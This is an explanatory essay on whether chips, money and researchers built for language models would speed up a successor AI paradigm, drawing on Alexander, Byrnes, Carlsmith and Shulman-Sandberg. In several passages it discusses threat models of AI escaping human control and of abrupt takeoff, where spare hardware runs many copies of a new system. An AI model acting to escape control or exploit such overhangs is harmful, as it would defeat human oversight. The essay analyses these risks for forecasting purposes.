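# Whether compute, capital and talent built for language models would speed a successor paradigm

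## What the question is and what it depends on

Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that companies train mainly to predict text and then refine with further training. They are the dominant kind of AI in 2026, and people who debate whether AI could cause a catastrophe, for instance because systems more capable than humans escape human control, usually have LLMs in mind. One popular response is that such systems might be dangerous but are not close. Its proponents argue that LLMs have limits that more scale will not remove, so they will stall before they reach general human-level ability and a different kind of AI will have to replace them. Nobody has invented that replacement yet, and inventions of that size take a long time, so they conclude that the danger is far off.

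Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, opens with a version of this argument and disputes that its conclusion follows. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI systems that would not be LLMs, made a related complaint three years earlier in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023), using two essays as examples. Sarah Constantin's "Why I am not an AI doomer" grants that human-level AI is possible, that it would kill everyone by default, and that giving it human values is very hard. She doubts only that it will come soon and by way of bigger LLMs. Venkatesh Rao argues that a text-trained model will never be a powerful agent in the world, though an AI with a robot body could be, and treats this as a reason to dismiss the risk. Byrnes replies that people will then build the robots. He also expects LLMs to fall short, but says he would worry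 slightly less if he thought they were sufficient.

How long a successor to LLMs would take to arrive depends partly on the resources it starts with. LLMs have drawn enormous quantities of chips, money and skilled labor into one field, and these would still exist if LLMs stalled. A successor that could use them might grow from a laboratory experiment to a very large system much faster than LLMs did.

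### Training compute, accelerators and frontier labs

A neural network is a program with a great many adjustable numbers. Training it means showing it examples and repeatedly adjusting those numbers to reduce its errors. Engineers count the arithmetic this takes in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation, and call the total for a whole training run its training compute. They rate chips in FLOP per second. Most of the work runs on accelerators, chips such as GPUs and TPUs that do neural network arithmetic quickly. Companies install them in large data centers and also use them to run the finished model for its users.

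A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI systems of its day. These companies improved LLMs in large part by scaling them up with more data, compute and money. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, says the most expensive LLM training run of 2019, for OpenAI's GPT-2, cost a few tens of thousands of dollars, and the largest runs five years later cost a few tens of millions.

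A compute overhang is existing computing power that a new method can use as soon as it arrives, either to train one large system or to run many copies of a smaller one.

### Why LLMs might stall

The question is conditional. Nobody has to believe that LLMs will stall in order to ask what would follow if they did.

There are reasons to take the condition seriously. Carlini, a computer scientist who wrote his essay shortly before he joined Anthropic, lists several ways in which scaling could fail. The training data or the compute could run out, each further gain could take more resources than expected, funders could lose patience, or the networks could have a limit that only a new architecture or training method would lift. He compares this last possibility to a trip to the moon, where a taller tower or a hot air balloon gets you closer but only a rocket can get you there. But he finds the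 comparison weak, because physical laws explain why balloons cannot reach the moon and nobody has found such a law for LLMs. LLMs have also done a number of things that people said they could not do, including some that he had ruled out himself. In March 2025 he thought that human-level AI within three years and a five-year plateau were both possible.

Byrnes describes two groups of people who expect LLMs to stall. One group has a theory of what very powerful AI requires and thinks LLMs lack the right structure for it. The other extrapolates from the LLMs they have seen and concludes that data or compute will run out before LLMs get that far. He adds that LLMs could keep improving and still count as stalled if they slowed so much that another approach reached very powerful AI first.

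### Where language models stood in November 2026

Broad measures of AI capabilities show no stall. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, so that analysts can compare models across years in which individual tests became too easy. An index value means little by itself, but for each benchmark Epoch fits a curve that converts the value into an expected score.

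Epoch AI calculates that the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Models without this ability gained only 6 points a year. On 11 November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the two models released in September 2024, scores about 137 in Epoch's table, so the gain is about 37 points in 26 months. The comparison is rough, since Epoch moved the index to a new statistical model (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*) and scores from different editions may not match exactly. Fable 5.2 also ranked first on a second index, from the firm Artificial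 Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI finds that no later model has led for much more than three months.

OpenAI has published a measure of how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on text prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the graph as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and renewed improvement from GPT-5.3. Nearly all the improvement in those three years came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. OpenAI concedes that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. If the reading is right, though,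 it is a reason not to infer that LLMs have stalled because one way of improving them has. *A Bear Case*, a sceptical essay of 2025, took the modest gains of GPT-4.5 as support for the view that no known approach leads to human-level AI, but OpenAI's reasoning models were already improving through a different approach.

METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied from inside Anthropic whether AI progress has sped up. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released, and the public models alone could still reflect a single jump with no lasting change of pace. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*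 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also from METR, adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

Results from actual work are less smooth. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without supervision) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses figures from OpenAI and Google to argue that the length of task AI can handle in real work is far shorter than benchmark charts project, and that the gap is widening. This disputes how steep the projections are, but progress does not seem to have stalled, since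 OpenAI's estimated success rate doubled in seven months.

### What a plateau would look like

Byrnes had used the word "plateau" since 2023. In June 2026 he added a note to his essay saying that he stood by its substance but regretted the word. He says he should have written that LLMs may or may not keep improving at some things but will always be bad at certain others, and that those others matter so much that LLMs will never transform the world in the way he has in mind. His example is chess programs. Stockfish 18 (2026) easily beats Stockfish 17 (2024), which easily beats Stockfish 16 (2023), and there is no plateau in sight, but no chess program is going to take over the world. He allows that one could still call the lasting weakness of LLMs in some areas a plateau, in the sense that a chess program would be stuck at 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia.

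"Plateau" should mean that LLMs stop improving at the abilities needed for general human-level work, even if they keep improving elsewhere. An index of benchmarks could keep climbing through such a plateau if its benchmarks didn't test the missing abilities. Naam sees roughly this selection effect, because benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks that a program can grade. So the climb to 174 is strong evidence against the view that data or compute would have run out by now, but weaker evidence against theories about what LLMs lack.

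One candidate for a persistent gap is learning from experience. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced EBR-bench, a test built on a complex board game, and reported that AI systems struggle to learn from their own play. Newer models may have narrowed that gap since. Carlini advises sceptics to name in advance a threshold that, if crossed, would change their minds. Byrnes declines to argue his case in public because he fears that, if he is right, doing so would help someone build the successor sooner. That position is consistent, but it leaves outsiders with no way to test his case.

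### What a successor could inherit

Suppose that a plateau comes. Four things would outlast it:

- Chips and data centers: the accelerators themselves, with the buildings, power supply and networking around them.
- Money: the revenue and investment that pay for large training runs, at the frontier labs and at "neolabs", which are recently founded, heavily funded AI research companies that usually have few or no products.
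- Researchers: the people who know how to train very large networks and how to work out why a run has failed.
- AI coding and research agents: LLM-based tools that write software and that set up and watch over experiments.

Whether compute, capital and talent built for language models would bring a successor forward depends on which part of the delay they affect. Discovery time is the time until someone finds a successor method that works at small scale. Scale-up time runs from that result to a system trained with as much computation as the largest training runs of the day. The total delay is the sum of the two, and shortening one does not shorten the other.

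How much the inheritance matters depends on how long discovery takes. Suppose, for illustration, that discovery takes fifteen years and scale-up takes five. If compute, capital and talent inherited from language models cut scale-up to one year, the successor arrives in year sixteen instead of year twenty, and someone who thought the danger was far off has little reason to reconsider. If discovery takes two years, the same saving moves the arrival from year seven to year three.

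Chips and data centers help most directly with scale-up, because a lab that already has the hardware does not have to wait for it to be manufactured and installed. They help with discovery only to the extent that it depends on running many experiments; if what is missing is an idea, more chips may not produce it. They could even misdirect the search, since researchers tend to pursue what runs well on the machines they have. The computer scientist Sara Hooker calls this the "hardware lottery", in which an idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is the best idea. Money also readily buys scale-up, but its effect on discovery depends on whether investors back unproven ideas or only more of what already sells. Researchers could shorten both discovery and scale-up, although the skills differ, and an expert at running enormous training jobs may not be the person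 who thinks of a replacement for them. The engineering of a scale-up looks like work that AI agents already do in part, but whether they could help find a new paradigm is much more contested.

Discovery time and scale-up time are not perfectly separable. A method may look unpromising until somebody tries it at a moderately large scale, and then plentiful compute speeds up discovery too. A short scale-up also doesn't have to come from inherited compute, capital and talent. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a "brain-like" successor, which he thinks may need little scaling.

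Discovery time is the harder of the two to estimate. Byrnes thought in 2023 that ten or twenty years is more than enough time to invent, refine and scale techniques that do not yet exist, given how much the field had changed over the previous ten or twenty. This is a reason not to be confident that the wait will be long, though he says it is not a forecast that it will be short.

### How different a successor might be

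"New paradigm" can refer to changes of very different sizes. Byrnes's essay divides transformative AI, his term for AI that would radically change the world, into six categories, A to F. LLMs fall under A and B, and his "plateau-ist" expects those two, and usually C as well, to fall short. Byrnes thinks E is the most likely, and he describes it as outside "deep" neural networks, the many-layered kind that LLMs and most other modern AI use. *Summaries of top forum posts* (2023), a digest of posts from that April, reduces the list to an LLM, something similar to or involving LLMs, or a quite different algorithm.

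For the purpose of asking what a successor could reuse, it is more useful to divide the range according to what changes.

The smallest change is a new training method on today's networks. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design that dates from 2017. A commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that one can believe a transformer trained to predict text will never reach human-level ability and still believe that one trained toward some other goal will. Reasoning models are a modest example of such a change. Developers kept the networks and the hardware but relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Most people still call the result an LLM. A successor of this kind could probably use nearly all the compute, capital and talent built for LLMs.

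A larger change would replace the transformer with another deep-learning architecture. The new system would still be a many-layered network trained on accelerators by small adjustments to its weights, so the general skills and much of the software would carry over. How well existing chips suited it would depend on its arithmetic and on how much data it moved between chips.

The largest change is a method outside deep learning, such as an algorithm modeled closely on the brain. Byrnes notes that brains do contain neural networks, but not "deep" ones, and that experts disagree about whether the differences matter. Experience with transformers might be of little use in getting such an algorithm to work. Accelerators might also run it badly, though it might need so little computation that this would hardly matter.

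The argument that danger is far off is strongest when "a new paradigm" means one of the larger changes. Someone who says LLMs need a new paradigm, but means only a different way of training the same networks, may well be right, but that is no reason to expect a long delay.

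## The view that a successor would scale quickly on what already exists

In May 2026 Scott Alexander argued in an Astral Codex Ten essay on new paradigms that a new method could grow to the size of the largest AI systems soon after its invention. He assumes for the sake of argument that LLMs will never reach human-level ability, then asks how far back researchers would have to go to find a better route. He lists as landmarks neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. He treats the list as an evolutionary tree, in which a successor would share some ancestors with LLMs and then branch off.

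Alexander doubts that the branch lies very far back. The human brain is a neural network, so he expects the successor to be one too, and probably a deep one. He adds that two of the best-known LLM sceptics don't call for a much bigger change. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks human-level AI may come from deep learning without LLMs, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else.

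Scale-up occupies only one short passage of the essay. Set out as steps, the argument is:

1. Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and ChatGPT, the first commercial success built on it.
2. AI companies spent most of those five years scaling up.
3. That scaling up is now done.
4. So if somebody invents a new paradigm in 2030, a frontier lab that is willing to bet on it can quickly supply enough compute to train models the size of a human brain.

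The claim about the five years is historical, and the best check on it is how earlier methods spread. The claim that the scaling is done holds for a successor only if it runs well on the chips that companies bought for LLMs. The argument also requires a lab willing to bet on the successor, and Alexander thinks labs will not do so while LLMs are still improving.

### How much time existing compute would save

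Alexander puts no number on "quickly". Suppose researchers show that a new method works in a training run of 10^22 FLOP. Nvidia's widely used H100 accelerator has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and real training runs achieve perhaps a third of that. A small company could afford this run, which would take 64 H100s about five days. The largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 50,000 times as much.

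If the new method could not use what was built for language models, its training runs would have to grow along with the supply of chips and money. At fivefold growth a year, roughly the pace of the largest runs in the early 2020s, a 50,000-fold increase would take ln(50,000) / ln(5), or about 6.7 years.

Suppose the chips already exist and a lab can use them. The lab would still not want to scale up 50,000-fold at once, because methods that work at one size often fail at the next for unforeseen reasons. If it scales up tenfold at a time, it needs log10(50,000), or about 4.7, steps. At three to four months a step, that takes 14 to 19 months, which is about five years less.

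The three to four months per step is an assumption, and the result is quite sensitive to it. At six months per step, the climb takes 28 months. At a year per step, it takes 4.7 years, and the existing chips save only about two years.

Part of each step is machine time, which is easy to estimate. Suppose the largest run keeps its cluster busy for 100 days, which implies about 174,000 H100s at the efficiency assumed above. The same cluster could in principle do a run of 10^23 FLOP in half an hour, 10^24 in about five hours, 10^25 in two days and 10^26 in twenty days. With the final 100 days, the total is about four months. The other ten to fifteen months of the 14-to-19-month estimate go on work such as finding out why a run went wrong, rewriting software and collecting suitable data. More chips would not obviously shorten that work, although skilled people and AI coding agents might.

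In *The Problem* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, makes the optimistic assumption about hardware when comparing AI with the human brain. It observes that the width of the birth canal limits the brain's growth, while giving an AI ten times the compute is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many GPUs. MIRI adds that this is "sometimes not literally trivial". The comparison is fair, but it concerns how easily one can add chips, and the machine-time estimate suggests that adding chips would be the smaller part of the work.

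The compute a successor must match may also grow. Companies have probably trained larger systems since September 2025, and if LLMs had not fully stalled, the largest runs might keep growing while the new method caught up. If they grew fivefold a year, catching up would take 17 to 25 months, which is only modestly longer. When the chips already exist, each further tenfold increase in the target adds one step of three or four months. It would add about seventeen months if the successor's compute could grow only fivefold a year. The more LLM training compute has grown before LLMs stall, the more time a successor saves by using the existing chips.

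### The argument that a late breakthrough would be abrupt

The idea that unused hardware could make a breakthrough sudden is older than LLMs. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) responded to an argument that several AI researchers had made in different forms. These researchers argued that cheap hardware would soon match the brain and that software for human-level AI would follow within a couple of decades, so human-level AI would arrive around the middle of the century. Sandberg summarized the response in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). By "singularity" he means the point at which AI becomes good enough at AI research to set off rapid further progress, an "intelligence explosion".

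Critics had pointed out that the weak step in the argument is the one from hardware to software. Shulman and Sandberg looked at how much better hardware had improved AI. They found some large gains, for instance in chess and computer vision, but in many areas the link was weak, and better software often brought larger gains. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much.

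They suggested that AI research has a serial bottleneck, meaning that some steps have to happen one after another. Important ideas are rare, and each experiment has to finish before anyone can build on its result. Sandberg's example is that 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

If hardware rather than software is the limit, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as somebody can afford the computer for it. It will need nearly all of that computer, leaving little to run more copies, so further progress can go only as fast as hardware grows. If software is the limit, hardware will keep improving during the long wait for the right ideas. By the time they come, computers will be far more powerful than a human-level AI requires, so its owners can immediately run many copies, or a faster or bigger version.

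So someone optimistic about software should expect human-level AI early, followed by fairly gradual change, while a pessimist should expect it late, followed by abrupt change. Sandberg concludes that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth, which is what people who take comfort from the limits of LLMs usually hope for. He considers the abrupt case more dangerous because it leaves little time to make the AI docile and rewards whoever moves first.

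The evidence from before 2010 now looks weaker. Neural networks improved enormously in the following decade and a half, in large part because researchers gave them more compute, so hardware and software progress are less separate than the 2010 argument implies. Even so, if the missing ingredient is an idea that more compute cannot supply, compute accumulates while people look for it. In 2010, Shulman and Sandberg could rely on computers getting cheaper whether or not AI made progress. Now, much of the compute that a successor to LLMs would inherit exists because LLMs attract money, so a long stall in AI progress could slow the growth of compute even if the existing chips stayed in place.

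The overhang in this argument also differs somewhat from Alexander's. He is thinking about training one large system, whereas Sandberg and the research group AI Impacts are thinking mainly about running AI systems that have already been built. *Hardware overhang* (AI Impacts, 2018) gives the usual definition, a situation in which "large quantities of computing hardware can be diverted to running powerful AI systems" once the software exists. It contrasts this with the case in which the software comes first and hardware is still expensive, so that the first powerful AI is costly and remains rare.

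The overhang in training compute shortens the scale-up, so the first powerful system arrives sooner. The overhang in compute for running copies does not change that date, but it determines how much the system can do in its first weeks. For example, the cluster described above performs about 6 × 10^19 FLOP per second. If one copy of the successor needed 10^15 FLOP per second, a figure chosen only for illustration, the cluster could run nearly 60,000 copies at once.

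The chips used to train an AI can later run copies of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make this point in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, a page in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that if compute for building AIs is the bottleneck, the end of training frees a large amount of hardware, which can then run many fast-thinking AIs. There would therefore be an overhang for running copies even if the lab had used every chip it owned for training, unless the finished system needed so much compute that a whole training cluster could run only a few copies.

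The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a similar possibility in *Superintelligence* (2014). He used "recalcitrance" for how hard it is to make a system more intelligent with a given amount of effort. According to the notes of an online reading group, *Superintelligence 6*, he thought that recalcitrance could be very low if a single last insight arrived "when much else is ready", and that a project might then grow by orders of magnitude just by buying hardware. A critical comment in *Superintelligence 6* objects that hardware overhangs have probably been used up already and are one-off events. The one-off objection also applies to the catch-up calculation. Existing compute can scale a successor to the size of the largest LLMs, but after that its owners have to wait for new chips. Whether the overhang has been used up depends on whether LLMs would still need the chips when the successor arrived.

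### How soon the new method might come

All of this concerns what happens after somebody finds a method that works. For the time until then Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. One way to derive it is to assume that the present is a random moment in the gap between two breakthroughs. If T years have passed since the last one, the probability that the next arrives within t years is then

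P = t / (T + t).

Setting t equal to T gives 50%, so the median wait equals the time already elapsed. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for something equally revolutionary is nine years. Deep learning was sixteen years old by Alexander's dating, so the median wait for an advance of that size is sixteen years.

The probability reaches 25% when t is a third of T, which is 3 years for an advance on the scale of the transformer and 5.3 years for one on the scale of deep learning. Alexander rounds the latter to five and concludes that even people who think a new paradigm is needed should give it a 25% chance of appearing within three to five years. He points out that people who expect LLMs to suffice think they will take about as long.

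If there is a 25% chance of discovery within three years of May 2026, the method could exist by May 2029. From that date, with inherited compute and steps of three or four months, a system as large as the LLMs of 2025 could follow in the second half of 2030. At fivefold growth from a small start, it would follow around the beginning of 2036. If discovery took the median nine years instead, both dates would be six years later, and inherited compute would still save about five years.

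The formula has a long tail, which Alexander mentions only briefly. It gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years, and a 25% chance that the next advance on the scale of deep learning takes more than 48 years. Someone arguing that the danger is remote could cite these numbers as legitimately as Alexander cites his.

Commenters on the Astral Codex Ten essay objected to using the rule at all. One complained that it rests on a single data point. Another noted that in 2018 it would have predicted the next paradigm within about a year. A third found it odd that the forecast moves further away the longer nothing happens. Someone answered by describing a video game in which defeated enemies drop a rare item at an unknown rate. The longer you play without getting the item, the rarer you should think it is, and the longer you should expect to keep waiting.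 The objector accepted this but replied that it holds only when you know nothing else, and that we know quite a lot about past advances in AI.

That reply is sound, since forecasters can use the dates of several past advances. One reader proposed treating breakthroughs as random events that arrive at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). The answer then depends on which past gaps one averages. On Alexander's list, deep learning and the transformer are seven years apart. An average gap of that length gives a 35% chance of a new paradigm within three years, higher than his 25%, and makes a very long wait very unlikely. But the layered networks of 1967 and deep learning are 43 years apart, and an average gap of that length gives only a 7% chance. Alexander's figure therefore lies within a wide range, because we don't know which precedent applies.

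Alexander regards the rule as an upper bound on the wait. He concedes that ideas may get harder to find, but says that fields also attract more researchers, and that the two effects usually leave the time between advances about constant. Because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, he expects the next advance sooner than the rule implies. Yudkowsky and Soares reason in the same way in *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, reporting that private investment in AI was over twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2012 and that the number of research teams had grown sixfold.

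Alexander and the 2010 argument differ on this point. If ideas have to come one after another, six times as many teams will not find them six times as fast. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* offers a way to combine the two positions, in which the speed of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the means of dividing and coordinating the work. Its author thinks that inputs have usually been the tighter limit, which favors Alexander, but that coordination could matter much more if inputs grew extremely quickly.

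### Whether the successor is already "lying around"

Alexander offers the Lindy estimate to answer sceptics on their own terms, but he expects faster progress himself. He argues that past paradigms were useful because they let scaling continue after the previous one had stopped turning scale into results efficiently. In his view, LLMs still turn scale into results, so frontier labs do not need a replacement and will not risk pursuing one. If LLMs do hit a wall, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the labs try the proposals they already have, after which scaling would resume where it left off and at the same rate. He concludes that even someone who thinks LLMs will fail should forecast AI progress by extending the LLM trend.

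This view is a much stronger claim than the Lindy estimate, which gives even odds that a transformer-sized advance will take more than nine years. It requires that a suitable method already exists and that the labs can recognize it. There are many candidates. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes LeCun's, called JEPA. An LLM predicts the next piece of text, while a JEPA system predicts a compressed summary that leaves out unimportant detail. LeCun wants to pair it with another system that acts, observes the consequences and learns from them.

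A method that had already been scaled up beyond the laboratory would also need less further scaling. Going from 10^25 FLOP to 5 × 10^26 takes only 1.7 tenfold steps, or five to seven months on the assumption used earlier. Alexander's "few months" is therefore plausible for a proposal already tested at a fairly large scale, but not for one that exists only as a small experiment.

One reader raised a good objection. Smaller companies with hundreds of millions of dollars cannot match the frontier labs' scale, so they already have every reason to try alternatives, yet no alternative has overtaken LLMs. Either the available proposals do not work, or the good ones show their advantage only at sizes that small companies cannot afford. Alexander's argument requires the second explanation, in which case the large labs' compute would help with discovery as well as scale-up. Another reader added that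 a method that uses little compute will remain a research toy if its abilities level off below those of the best LLMs.

The switch might also be less sudden than Alexander suggests. One commenter predicted a delay spread over six to twelve months, because a lab whose newest pretrained model disappoints can keep improving its previous one with later stages of training. That would give labs time to look for alternatives before their products stopped improving, but would also make the wall harder to recognize. Other commenters disagreed about whether investors would keep paying in the meantime. One expected an economic crash and a collapse in spending on data centers, while another thought demand for existing AI systems would sustain that spending.

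Yudkowsky and Soares share Alexander's conclusion but do not adopt his timetable. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, they explain that they write about LLMs because that approach currently works, and add that "Other approaches may achieve superintelligence soon, even if LLMs don’t." They expect the money and talent now in the field to overcome most obstacles. But in *But won’t we run out of data*, they allow that AI techniques could still hit a wall and give humanity "a respite of some sort", without saying how long it might last.

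## The view that a successor would need very little of what exists

Scott Alexander's argument is about how quickly frontier labs could supply a new method with an enormous amount of compute, but Steven Byrnes doubts that the method would need it. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he forecast that a successor to LLMs would go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years at most, on hardware that a small research group could afford. By superintelligence he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain. If he is right, the data centers built for LLMs would contribute almost nothing to training the successor but would affect how many copies of it could run.

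### The cortex as proof that a compact algorithm exists

Byrnes argues from the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he considers the main source of human intelligence. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. He thinks it runs more or less a single learning algorithm that starts out random and acquires its abilities through experience. He also thinks the brain's algorithm has to be fairly simple, because the genome has only about 25,000 genes, which must also specify the rest of the body. Yet brains of this one design invented farming, science and computers, which had no obvious connection to life on the African savannah.

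Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers of the neocortex do. Byrnes points out that a correct and complete theory would let somebody write a simulation that could do whatever a person can do, but existing simulations are toys. He concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

In early 2026 Byrnes told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that he expects LLMs to fail when new ideas have to build on other new ideas for months or years. An LLM stores most of its knowledge in its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, but what it learns afterwards stays in its context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at one time. Humans went from 30,000 BC to the present without anyone giving them new training data, and he doubts that millions of LLMs in a sealed box could do the same.

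The obvious objection is that somebody would already have found a much better algorithm if one existed, because the rewards are so large. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier are rare when the potential profit is extreme. He offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin, and notes that a million-dollar prize has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. These examples show that a valuable idea can go undiscovered, but not that this is usual. The cortex is better evidence that there is something to find, though we can infer little from it about how long the search will take.

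### One gaming GPU

Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, and also to train it from scratch. He adds that the training would take a thousandth of the compute used to train the LLMs of 2022. He bases the figure for those LLMs on Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the successor would need about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Byrnes's figure of 2 × 10^22 FLOP does not quite match his statement that training on a single gaming GPU might take "many months". His example of such a GPU, Nvidia's RTX 4090, has a peak speed of about 8 × 10^13 FLOP per second and would need more than seven years, so "many months" implies a total several times smaller. In practice he expects researchers to use at least ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s at peak speed would need 23 days to reach that total. His figures therefore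 agree to within about a factor of ten, and he does not claim more precision than that.

He explained the GPU figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), where he gave a 75% probability that one RTX 4090 would be enough to run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. The estimate is for running the AI, and it assumes that people, or the AI itself, have already spent a few years making the algorithm more efficient.

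### Estimates of the brain's computation

Byrnes's calculation relies mainly on Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considered four methods and gave most weight to one that adds up the computation needed to reproduce what the brain's parts do. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second overall. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to match the brain, and put the probability that more than 10^21 is needed at less than 10%.

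A person of about 30 has lived for 10^9 seconds. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, it has done 10^24 FLOP in that time, a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. The table repeats the calculation for other values. Its last column uses the cluster from the previous section, 174,000 H100s running at a third of peak speed.

| Brain's computation (FLOP per second) | Where the figure comes from | Lifetime total (FLOP) | Compared with GPT-4 | Time on the cluster |
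|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | Low end of Carlsmith's range | 10^22 | 1/2,000 | 3 minutes |
| 10^14 | Byrnes's upper bound | 10^23 | 1/200 | half an hour |
| 10^15 | Carlsmith: probably enough | 10^24 | 1/20 | 5 hours |
| 10^17 | High end of Carlsmith's range | 10^26 | 5 times | 20 days |
| 10^21 | Carlsmith: under 10% that more is needed | 10^30 | 50,000 times | 550 years |

Byrnes's 2 × 10^22 FLOP is therefore near the bottom of the range. Carlsmith's central figure gives a total 50 times higher, which is still far below the 5 × 10^26 FLOP of the largest run in Epoch AI's estimates. Even the top of Carlsmith's main range is below that. So a successor that learned as efficiently as a person could train on existing hardware under nearly all of these estimates. Whether a small group could afford it depends on which estimate is right. One commenter on Byrnes's essay put a human lifetime at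 about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and estimated that this much compute cost roughly $200,000 in 2025.

Byrnes reaches his lower figure by reducing Carlsmith's inputs to 10^13 to 10^14 signals per second and 1 FLOP per signal, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP per second. He then argues for a further reduction of perhaps a factor of 100, because an engineer who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for silicon without imitating neurons. He says he is stating that factor without justification. One of his illustrations is a video game console from 1990 with a 3 megahertz processor. A program that reproduced the console perfectly struggled to keep up on a 3 gigahertz PC, while less exact but good enough programs had run on 25 megahertz PCs in the 1990s. The illustration makes a reduction plausible, but the factor of 100 is a guess.

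Other forecasters put the requirement much higher than Byrnes does. When he wrote in 2023, the median estimate of 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus was that running a human-level AI would take 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second five years after its first demonstration. He calls this at least 3,000 times too high. He also notes that the question set a lower bar than matching von Neumann's abilities, and that forecasters may have had a scaled-up LLM in mind.

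### What the brain estimates leave out

Carlsmith warns that the numbers are back-of-the-envelope calculations in an unsettled field. He is a philosopher by training. He consulted more than 30 experts, but he thinks the way he found them may have favored people sympathetic to low estimates.

His figures also cover only arithmetic. A computer has to store what the system knows and move it to the processor in time, and these limits often matter more in practice. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* calculated that the brain's 100 trillion connections, at one byte each, would fill 100 terabytes, while an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. Byrnes answers that the brain has far more connections than learned information. He estimates this information at no more than about 100 billion bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit. Another commenter objected that a GPU reaches its rated speed only on dense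 blocks of multiplication, whereas few of the brain's connections are active at any moment, so a gaming GPU might run a brain-like algorithm much more slowly.

Training compute matters most to what a successor would inherit, but the evidence about it is the thinnest. The lifetime total assumes that a machine could learn as much from a given amount of computation as a person does, and LLMs are nowhere near that. Byrnes remarks that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about seven orders of magnitude lower for brains than for LLMs, and that he has no great explanation for the difference. If a successor ran on 10^14 FLOP per second but had a ratio like that of LLMs, training it would take around 10^30 FLOP, or 2,000 times the largest run in Epoch AI's estimates. It would then need everything the LLM industry had built and much more.

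The lifetime total also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain's starting design over many millions of lifetimes. Byrnes thinks a small team could recover whatever fine-tuning matters by trial and error. If the design contains more fine-tuning than he expects, the trials themselves would take a lot of compute.

### From "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence

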